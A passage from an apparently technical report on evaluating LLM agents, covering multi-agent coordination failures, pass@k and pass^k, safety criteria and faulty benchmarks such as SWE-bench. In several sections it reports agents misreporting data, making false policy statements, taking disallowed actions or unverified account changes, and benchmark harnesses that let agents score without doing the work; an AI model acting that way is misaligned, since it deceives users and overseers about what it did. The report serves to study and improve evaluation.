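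But if the event hadn't happened, the same criticism would have reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.11. Discussion helps when the minority is wrong and hurts when it is right, so a single case can't show whether it helps overall. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines only runs that reached a wrong answer, so it can't show this either. A harness can reduce the risk by recording each agent's answer before the discussion starts.

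Agents can also fail to coordinate on when to stop. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the roles so that the chief executive had the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and user requests. That gain is only three more successes on a set of 32 tasks, which could easily be chance. Cemri and colleagues call the change a workflow adjustment in one place and an improved role specification in another, so it is also unclear whether the gain came from a new rule in the software or from clearer instructions.

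### What MAST shows about coordination

Cemri and colleagues found failure rates from 41% to 86.7% in seven multi-agent systems. They didn't run a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so these rates don't show whether teamwork caused the failures.

"Inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 32.3% of the labels, but 13.2 points of this are reasoning–action mismatches and 7.4 are tasks that drift from their goal, both of which a lone agent can also produce. Information withholding and ignored input, which require a second agent, together make up only 2.75% of all labels.

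MAST counts cases in which an agent did another agent's job as a system design issue. Including them brings the share to 4.25%. Conversation resets and failures to ask for clarification account for another 9%, but some of those may have involved a user rather than another agent. So the labels that clearly concern teamwork make up between about 4% and 13% of the total.

Later papers often make a much stronger claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to model limits. That figure matches the sum of MAST's system design and inter-agent categories in the sample of 210 traces (41.8% plus 36.9%). But the system design category includes repeated steps and not knowing when to stop, which are common in single agents. The paper also attributes the 41% to 87% failure rates to systems "in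 production", although they come from benchmark tasks.

MAST therefore doesn't show that coordination is the main problem, but it doesn't rule this out either, because label counts measure harm poorly. One missing fact can ruin a run, while several repeated steps may only waste time. A coordination fault can also cause other faults that receive their own labels. For example, a judge could label the phone agent's repeated logins as step repetition. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can result from withholding, ignored input or lost context, which are hard to tell apart in a trace.

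### One agent against several

A better test is to give the same tasks to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all using the same tools and task prompts, across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark.

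In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs together without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange messages directly. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst of the four teams. (Three of the worst-team rates are calculated from published percentage changes.)

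| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
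| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis, where even the worst team scored 20 points higher. The next two wins are small, and picking the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates them. On Terminal-Bench, the best team had about one more success in 160 attempts than the single agent.

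Kim and colleagues explain the contrast by how well each task divides. To assess a merger, one agent can study the regulatory news, another the company's filings and another the effect on its operations. They don't have to wait for one another, and each can study its own part in more depth. In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in the grid and crafting it. When a team did the task, only one of its three agents did necessary work. Another was assigned to research the recipe, although the lookup was instant, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

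The relative change in performance from using a team averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and teams. Without the financial analysis benchmark, and with equal weight for every other result, teams did about 15% worse than single agents. Models from all three developers improved on financial analysis with a centralised team, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report 63.1% overall, while the results by developer average about 72%.

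The budgets were also only partly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds, so each agent in a team had fewer rounds than the single agent. They describe total tokens as matched in one place, but elsewhere report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent "at matched performance". Extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain on financial analysis, while having fewer rounds per agent may have hurt teams on PlanCraft, where every step depends on the one before.

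Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this threshold is at best a rough guide. Their table contains exceptions in both directions. A decentralised team did better than a single agent on WorkBench (where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time), and a centralised team did worse than one on Terminal-Bench (where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time). The calculation also relies on an estimated effect of team size that they couldn't distinguish from zero.

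The other result is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, with average failure rates of 63.0% and 53.4%. The amplification figure also didn't help to predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

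### Splitting information as well as work

CooperBench makes coordination harder by showing each agent the description of only its own feature. Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit of 100 actions per agent, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the gap. But the single agent could read both descriptions, which CooperBench's documentation calls an advantage of "perfect information". The gap therefore reflects the effect of splitting the information as well as the work.

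Some of these failures could be bad coding. To test this, Khatua and colleagues looked at pairs of features that the agents could each add when working alone. The best models still failed on about half of these pairs when working together. This is good evidence of a coordination problem, but the failure rate may overstate the problem's size, since an agent that succeeds once won't always succeed again. If each agent repeated its success 80% of the time, both would do so only 64% of the time, even with perfect coordination.

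Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten. Even if there were just ten tasks, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Most of these tasks can therefore be solved when the work is split.

Larger teams did worse still. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the decline may occur because more features have to work at once. If each extra agent added one feature and every feature had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual declines were steeper, although the tasks came from only three sets of features.

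*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in its web development tasks was lowest with about eight agents, which seems to favour large teams. But total token use kept rising as the team grew. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, the larger team would use 20% fewer tokens per agent but 60% more in total. A developer would need to compare the total cost with the quality of the finished application.

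### Changing only the structure

A team of agents often has more tools or text than the single agent it is compared with, so any advantage may come from the extra information rather than from better coordination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tries to separate the two. It uses one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools, prompt template and output limit per call, and varies only how the agents work together. It tests five configurations on 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web.

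Before the experiment, the researchers predicted how each configuration would affect two qualities of the forecasts. One was calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The other was how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. Three of the five predictions were right.

The results suggested a difference mainly between the configuration that pushed agents towards consensus and the others, but no difference between pairs of configurations remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Total computation also varied, because some structures called the model more often. The experiment is cleaner than most, but it is too small to show which structure works best, and the lost minority view is a single example.

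Liu and colleagues sorted 851 MAST traces by how the agents communicated to see whether different team structures produce different faults. They found an association between structure and type of fault that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Agents that passed work forward in stages withheld and ignored information more often. Checking faults were more common than expected in teams with a central coordinator, and teams that shared a common pool of messages had more mismatches between reasoning and action.

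The MAST traces can't show that structure caused these differences, because each structure came from particular systems with their own tasks and prompts. Liu and colleagues partly address this with 408 further traces from a single harness that could use any of the structures, and report broadly similar patterns. But some of their descriptions don't match MAST. They describe mode 2.2 as a violation of the specification, whereas in MAST it means failing to ask for clarification. A developer can use the patterns to decide which faults to look for first, but they aren't a reliable guide to choosing a structure.

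### Better models or better design

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because even groups of capable people fail when they are badly organised. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also treats a team of agents like a firm, in which each additional member should bring more benefit than cost. The evidence for this view comes from changing the design while keeping the same model. A new role rule improved ChatDev, and an added check against the overall goal improved it more, though each gain was only a few tasks. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system design and inter-agent faults than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many checking faults.

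Changing the model can also have a large effect. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" faults than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same design, so the category's name doesn't show what caused the faults in it. Cemri and colleagues themselves argue that better message formats often won't fix inter-agent faults, because models also need to work out what other agents need to know, which may require training.

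The best evidence that more capable models could remove coordination faults comes from the human pairs in CooperBench. They usually succeeded under the same constraints as the agents, so the setup can't be the only obstacle. In some successful runs, agents also divided up roles or files, or negotiated a single plan, without being told to. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the ability exists but isn't reliable. In Kim and colleagues' study, more capable models did better across the different team structures.

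Greater coding ability alone doesn't seem to be enough for agents to coordinate well. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about half of their solo success rate when they worked in pairs, while the weaker Qwen models lost less, partly because their solo rates were lower. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may even make coordination harder. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's reports.

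Better models might also remove coordination faults by making teams unnecessary. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. Teams seem most likely to become unnecessary for tasks like those in PlanCraft, where a single agent already does better than a team. This is less likely for research that divides into separate parts, since several agents can still cover more material in the same time.

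Some repairs need both a better design and a more capable model. CooperBench has an optional setting that lets agents exchange code through a shared repository, so an agent can inspect its partner's changes instead of trusting a message. But Khatua and colleagues list trouble with version control tools, which track and merge code changes, among the main reasons agents fail to coordinate. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use such tools better. To separate the effects of team design and model capability, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same tasks in the same team designs, with a single agent for comparison.

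## How averages and pass marks hide failures

Even a well-controlled comparison of agents usually ends with one success rate for each system. Computing that rate discards information twice. The pass mark reduces a whole run to 0 or 1, and the average then counts every 0 the same.

### The same score for different failures

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 flight changes like the one for booking K41, and each passes 70. Somebody then reads the failed runs:

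| What went wrong | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the run without changing the booking | 24 | 3 |
| Made a duplicate booking | 2 | 21 |
| Moved the passenger to the wrong flight | 4 | 6 |
| Total failures | 30 | 30 |

If the airline spends $5 of staff time on each change the agent never made and $60 to undo each duplicate booking or wrong flight, Agent A's failures cost 24 × $5 + 6 × $60, or $480. Agent B's cost 3 × $5 + 27 × $60, or $1,635. The agents also need different fixes. Checking the booking before the run ends would catch most of A's failures, while B probably needs tool descriptions that distinguish more clearly between `book_flight` and `change_flight`.

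Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found that three older models with similar success rates failed in different ways. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check traces against them. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench runs, in which the models succeeded between 37.5% and 41.4% of the time. Seven times, o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required identity check, a mistake the other two models never made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often failed to confirm that a change had worked, and GPT-4.1 most often made up information.

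The success rates are close partly because the researchers selected runs so that about 35% would be successes. The study therefore illustrates how models with similar scores can fail in different ways, but it isn't evidence that the three models are equally capable.

AgentPex also hides differences by combining its checks into an overall score out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 62.6 overall and o4-mini scored 62.9, but their scores for following the required workflow were 63.7 and 80.6.

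### Gains on easy tasks

A score can also rise while one failure mode remains unchanged. In another invented example, an airline tests its agent on 50 requests that contain every necessary detail and 50 that leave something out, such as the number of bags. The developer then releases a new version that no longer makes malformed tool calls.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed when the request was complete | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
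| Passed when a detail was missing | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Headline score | 60% | 75% |
| Failures from a malformed call | 15 | 0 |
| Failures from a guessed value | 20 | 20 |

The score rises by 15 points, but the agent guesses as often as before. Guesses go from half of all failures (20 of 40) to 80% (20 of 25), so someone who compared only these shares would think guessing had become more common. Counting each kind of failure per 100 runs is safer.

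The gain also depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the airline's real passengers leave something out, the old version succeeds 54% of the time (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50%) and the new one 60%. The success rate for real passengers therefore rises by six points instead of 15.

Real benchmarks also have to choose how much weight to give each kind of task. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and in 2024 GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues weighted the two domains equally, for an average of 48.2%. Weighting every task equally would have given 53.3%. The choice can reverse a ranking. Claude 3 Sonnet beat Mistral Large by 27.0% to 26.6% with the domains weighted equally, but would have lost by 26.7% to 28.2% with the tasks weighted equally.

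The two domains also test different skills. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks. They concluded that most of its retail successes probably came from common sense. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows a company's rules, and averaging it with the airline score hides this.

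### Repeated attempts at one task

An average over single attempts doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones each time. The measures pass@k and pass^k help distinguish these cases.

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues credit it to research on code generation, citing a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. It suits code generation because tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench in 2024, because a customer service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again.

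If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark then averages each estimate over all tasks. For example, two of the four K41 runs at the start of this report received a passing grade. Four runs form six possible pairs. One pair contains both passes and another contains both failures, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, and pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. Pass@1 is 50%.

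Pass@10 is a useful measure for a developer who can test ten patches and keep one that works. A passenger gets only one attempt, so the relevant measure is pass@1, the chance that a single request succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that *k* passengers with the same request would all get what they asked for.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o passed more than 60% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

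ShellBench has newer results. Koc and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on every combination of task, harness and effort level, which makes 1,500 cases. Its pass@1 was 62.5%, its pass@3 was 75.1% and its pass^3 was 48.8%. With the same 62.5% chance in every case, pass@3 would have been 94.7% and pass^3 24.4%. The full distribution follows from the three published rates:

| Attempts passed | Share of cases | Expected share with equal chances |
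|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

About a quarter of the cases failed all three times, nearly five times as many as we would expect if every case were equally likely to fail. Astra's failures are concentrated in particular cases. Retrying these cases would probably help little, so a developer should read their traces first. The rates don't show why these cases failed. The agent may have a real weakness, or the cases may include a criterion that no reasonable answer could meet.

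Some of the mixed results may come from the LLM judge. When it repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. An agent that produced the same work three times could therefore look inconsistent.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to get a separate measure of consistency. For Astra on ShellBench, this ratio would be 48.8/62.5, or 0.78, meaning that if one attempt at a case succeeds, two more attempts will both succeed about 78% of the time. The ratio still depends on the overall success rate, though. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, the ratio would be 0.81 at a 90% success rate and 0.25 at a 50% success rate.

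The comparison is fairer between agents with similar scores. Muse Wonder Full passed 47.4% of ShellBench attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0%, but Opus passed all three attempts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Muse. A user who repeats the same kind of task every week might prefer Opus, although it ranks lower. Repeated success is one part of reliability, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also considers how errors accumulate over a conversation.

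### Right results reached the wrong way

An agent can do the work correctly and still cause harm on the way. ShellBench tests for this with separate correctness and safety criteria, and its all-or-nothing grading requires a run to meet both kinds. These are the outcomes of all 53,100 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 23,552 | 44.4% |
| Met every correctness criterion but failed on safety | 2,589 | 4.9% |
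| Failed only on correctness | 21,197 | 39.9% |
| Failed on both | 5,751 | 10.8% |
| Unresolved | 11 | 0.02% |

Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. The rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 20.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The headline score gives these runs a zero, the same as a run that wrote a harmless but useless note.

Not all of the 2,589 runs did something dangerous. The most-failed safety criterion in the public tasks requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of submissions failed it. An answer that simply doesn't mention the pickup also fails. Koc and colleagues judge that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks can be failed by omission in this way, so the safety results partly measure completeness. Other criteria clearly concern harm. In a task about freight charges, 40.3% of submissions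 failed a criterion against recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The safety failures flagged by the judge are also uncertain. People confirmed only 10 of the 17 they checked, compared with 81 of 84 safety passes. The sample is small, but it suggests the judge is too strict on safety.

τ-bench has the opposite problem, because it can give full marks to a run that broke the rules. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success". Advani points out that it can't overlap with false success, since a corrupt success passes the benchmark and a false success fails it.

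To measure the effect on scores, Cao and colleagues added a gate of six yes-or-no checks. A run keeps its success only if the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. On the retail tasks, the gate changed the results as follows:

| Model | Success rate | With the gate | Pass^4 | With the gate |
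|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral drops from second place to third. In the airline successes that the gate rejected, GPT-5's most common violation was taking a disallowed action, Kimi's was making a false statement about the policy, and Mistral's was misreporting data, such as refund amounts and flight details.

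The gate is also all-or-nothing, so the share of successes with a violation depends heavily on which rules count. Sharma and colleagues found at least one violation in 48 of 58 fully successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 83%. But one rule forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and breaking it rarely matters to a customer. The model broke this rule in all but 12 of its 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 58 successes broke it.

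Checks written in code can give much lower violation rates. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports that 95% to 99% of successes on τ²-bench's airline tasks contained no violation under coded rules, although another model broke a rule in 17 of 98 passing runs.

People also disagree about what counts as a violation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators gave τ²-bench runs the same verdict on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. The automatic evaluators' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 they would have scored by calling every run compliant. Cao and colleagues confirmed a far higher share of their judge's flags, perhaps because agreeing with a specific flag is easier than judging a whole run from scratch.

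### When one missed criterion fails the run

All-or-nothing grading can also make an agent look much worse than it is. In ShellBench's dinner task, agents chose the right restaurant in nearly every attempt, but 331 of 531 attempts failed solely because they missed one of the nine criteria, which was to name their sources.

The user asked for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". The rubric expects five records, including the calendar, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. An answer that names only four of them scores zero, as does one that sends the party to a closed restaurant. If runs were scored by the share of criteria they met, the 152 passes and these 331 near-misses would bring the average to at least (152 + 331 × 8/9) / 531, or 84%, compared with a pass rate of 28.6%.

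With partial credit, an answer that disclosed a private family note but met the other eight criteria would score 89%, the same as a good recommendation with a missing source. Neither scoring rule distinguishes the two answers, but a list of the failed criteria would.

Whether agents named their sources depended partly on the harness. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine dinner attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues therefore rescored the benchmark without such criteria, and then also without criteria about using outdated information. These are the average scores for the five harnesses:

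| Harness | All criteria | Without source criteria | Without source or outdated-information criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 45.2% | 55.9% | 61.2% |
| Pi | 45.2% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
| Hermes | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Codex | 45.0% | 57.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 42.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Codex moved from fourth to first and OpenClaw from first to fourth, but the top four harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other originally and within 1.5 points after both removals. The order of the models hardly changed, while every harness gained at least 16 points.

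The higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Users had asked for the sources, and relying on an outdated file is often a serious mistake. But a reader who wants to know whether an agent can choose a restaurant needs a different score from someone checking its reasoning.

The grading also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrong "fail" on a criterion fails the whole run. On 278 decisions about single criteria, the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time (kappa of 0.75). People confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole submissions, so the accuracy of the final pass or fail result is unknown.

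### The case for a single score

Despite these losses, a single score has advantages, most obviously that it can rank agents. With several measures, one agent is seldom best at everything. Li and colleagues report success and unsafe actions separately in CLAWSBENCH. In the OpenClaw harness, the top five models completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of attempts at the safety tasks, and a model's rank on one measure did not predict its rank on the other. A buyer has to decide how much extra success would justify an extra unsafe action, and many would rather leave that decision to the benchmark's designers. Even Yao and colleagues, who invented pass^k, kept the average success rate as their main measure for comparing agents.

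Reporting one number also makes it harder for developers to pick a flattering result. On ShellBench, OpenClaw's and Codex's developers could both truthfully advertise first place, OpenClaw's under the original grading and Codex's without the source criteria. Developers have less room to choose if the main measure is fixed before anybody runs the benchmark.

A breakdown by failure mode also needs more data. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, an overall success rate of 70% already has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and each failure mode has far fewer cases. In the first invented example, the difference between 2 and 21 duplicate bookings is clear, but the difference between 4 and 6 wrong flights could easily be chance.

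Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Three attempts cost three times as much as one, and a run on ShellBench with GPT-6 Astra costs about $1.10 before grading, but AgentPex checks a trace for about two cents. People still have to verify some of the labels, although a small sample can be useful. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four to faults in the tasks. In the other 36, the agent gave a wrong argument or wrong information in about 20, made a wrong decision in nine and completed only part of the request in seven.

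### A score with a failure profile

A benchmark can keep its single score for ranking and publish a failure profile beside it. Much of the profile may already be in the data. The table below assembles one for two models from ShellBench's published results:

| Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score (pass@1) | 61.4% | 58.7% |
| Cases in which all three attempts passed | 45.8% | 44.8% |
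| Score without source or outdated-information criteria | 73.4% | 67.2% |
| Runs that failed a safety criterion | 9.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, among runs that left files | 9.4% | 15.8% |
| Runs that left no files | 0.3% | 5.7% |

The headline scores differ by less than three points, but Gemini failed a safety criterion about twice as often. Part of that gap is an artefact, because a run that leaves no files fails every criterion, including the safety ones. Among runs that left files, Gemini still failed on safety considerably more often. CLAWSBENCH avoids the artefact by giving an agent that does nothing a zero on safety tasks and giving negative scores only for harmful actions.

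The profile should also include the rate per run of each failure mode found in the traces, and a measure of how well the labellers agreed. The labelled sample should include passed runs as well as failed ones, or it will miss corrupt successes. Sharma and colleagues warn that overlapping rules can penalise one mistake twice, and that developers will stop reading reports in which trivial violations bury serious ones. They recommend merging duplicates and sorting violations by severity.

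Traces are needed because the criteria alone can't explain some of the largest differences. Gemini left no files in more than 13% of its runs in Pi and Claude Code, but this never happened in OpenClaw. A crash, a timeout and an agent that didn't save its work would all look the same in the scores, but each would need a different fix.

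## When the benchmark itself is at fault

Developers can learn about an agent from its failed runs only if those runs really failed. A grader can reject correct work or accept bad work, and a faulty task can be impossible or too easy for every agent. A developer who counts failure modes may then blame the agent for the benchmark's faults, or miss the agent's real faults in runs that passed.

### How grading errors distort a score and a count

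Suppose an agent attempts 100 flight changes and gets 60 of them right. The grader wrongly fails 5% of the good runs and wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones:

| | Graded as a pass | Graded as a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Bad runs | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The score is 61%, one point above the true success rate, because the false passes (4% of all runs) and false failures (3%) nearly cancel. But somebody who reads the 39 recorded failures will look for an agent's mistake in three runs that don't contain one, and will never see four of the bad runs. If the agent skipped the passenger's consent in eight of the 40 bad runs, including the four false passes, that reader would find only four of the eight cases.

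In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of bad runs that the grader passes and *b* the share of good runs that it fails,

score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With the same grader, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would score about 91%, and just over half of its recorded failures would be runs that had succeeded. Benchmark faults therefore become easier to see as scores approach the maximum. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports this for CORE-Bench, which now has a corrected version.

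The main faults differ in direction and in what they do to a count of failure modes:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | Raises it | Mistakes that the tests don't cover go uncounted |
| Leaked answers | Raises it | Weaknesses disappear on leaked tasks but remain on new ones |
| Shortcuts | Raises it | Runs that skipped the work count as successes |
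| Over-strict tests | Lowers it | Correct work counts as a wrong result or a broken requirement |
| Broken environments | Lowers it | Crashes and time limits can look like early stops or loops |
| Erring simulated users | Lowers it | The user's mistake can look like the agent's wrong argument or extra action |

The direction of a grading error also matters to a developer who trains an agent on the grades. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that false passes can reinforce bad work, while false failures can slow learning but don't reward bad work. The paper didn't measure either effect.

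### The audit of ten benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, for two properties. Task validity means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has done the task.

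Of the ten benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all had gaps in their reporting. Daniel Kang, a member of the team, counts severe problems in eight of them in his summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. In one of his examples, a WebArena task asked how long a route would take, and the agent answered "45 + 8 minutes". The benchmark's LLM judge accepted this, although 45 + 8 is 53 and the right answer was 63 minutes.

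That mistake is striking, but faults in WebArena's grading raised scores by only about 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The audit's larger figures don't all measure the same thing. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent did. Those tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right result is an unchanged database, and a good agent should pass them too. The 38% is what an agent can score without understanding the policy, not the amount by which a working agent's score is too high. But an agent could also pass those tasks by stopping after its first message, which would hide a lot of premature termination.

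Zhu and colleagues showed that the harness for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, would let an agent score 100% without completing any of them. They also re-examined code that an AI system had actually written for KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, and found a 31-point overestimate. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or layout in memory.

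OSWorld had the opposite problem. Some of its tasks use live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. The team estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. Kang's summary doesn't mention that the figure covers only one section. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

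Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts:

| Part | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Clear out data left by earlier tasks; keep answers out of the agent's reach; freeze the environment; show that a reference program can solve each task |
| Outcome validity | 20 | Accept equivalent wordings; reject answers that list every possibility; compare LLM judges with people; measure the quality of tests; allow every valid final state |
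| Reporting | 13 | Publish the data and harness; estimate the effect of known faults; report statistical uncertainty; include simple baselines |

The baselines are perhaps the easiest of these checks to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the author graded an agent that only repeated its instructions. Applying the whole checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of about 33 points.

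A well-reported benchmark can still contain faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues chose BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, as their example of high-quality reporting. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks that found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's team changed 21 of the 68 in a later update but not the other 47.

### SWE-bench and its successors

People wrote the problem reports and tests in SWE-bench for others on the same software project, who could ask questions. As a result, the tests often don't match the reports. The published fixes can also end up in a model's training data.

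Early work found mainly faults that raise scores. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the successful patches of one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises it, 32.67% of the successes involved a leaked solution and 31.08% passed weak tests. Without those cases, the success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. The second figure may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* explains that the tests were weak partly because the grader ran only the test files that the original fix had changed.

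In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems kept after three experts reviewed each of 1,699. The review removed many unclear descriptions and unfair tests, but SWE-Bench+ found that 37 of the 500 problems still leaked the solution in their report or discussion.

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

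- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the code. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the description. One description reported a single bug, while the tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362, which the model usually passed, so weak tests there would be more likely to go unnoticed.

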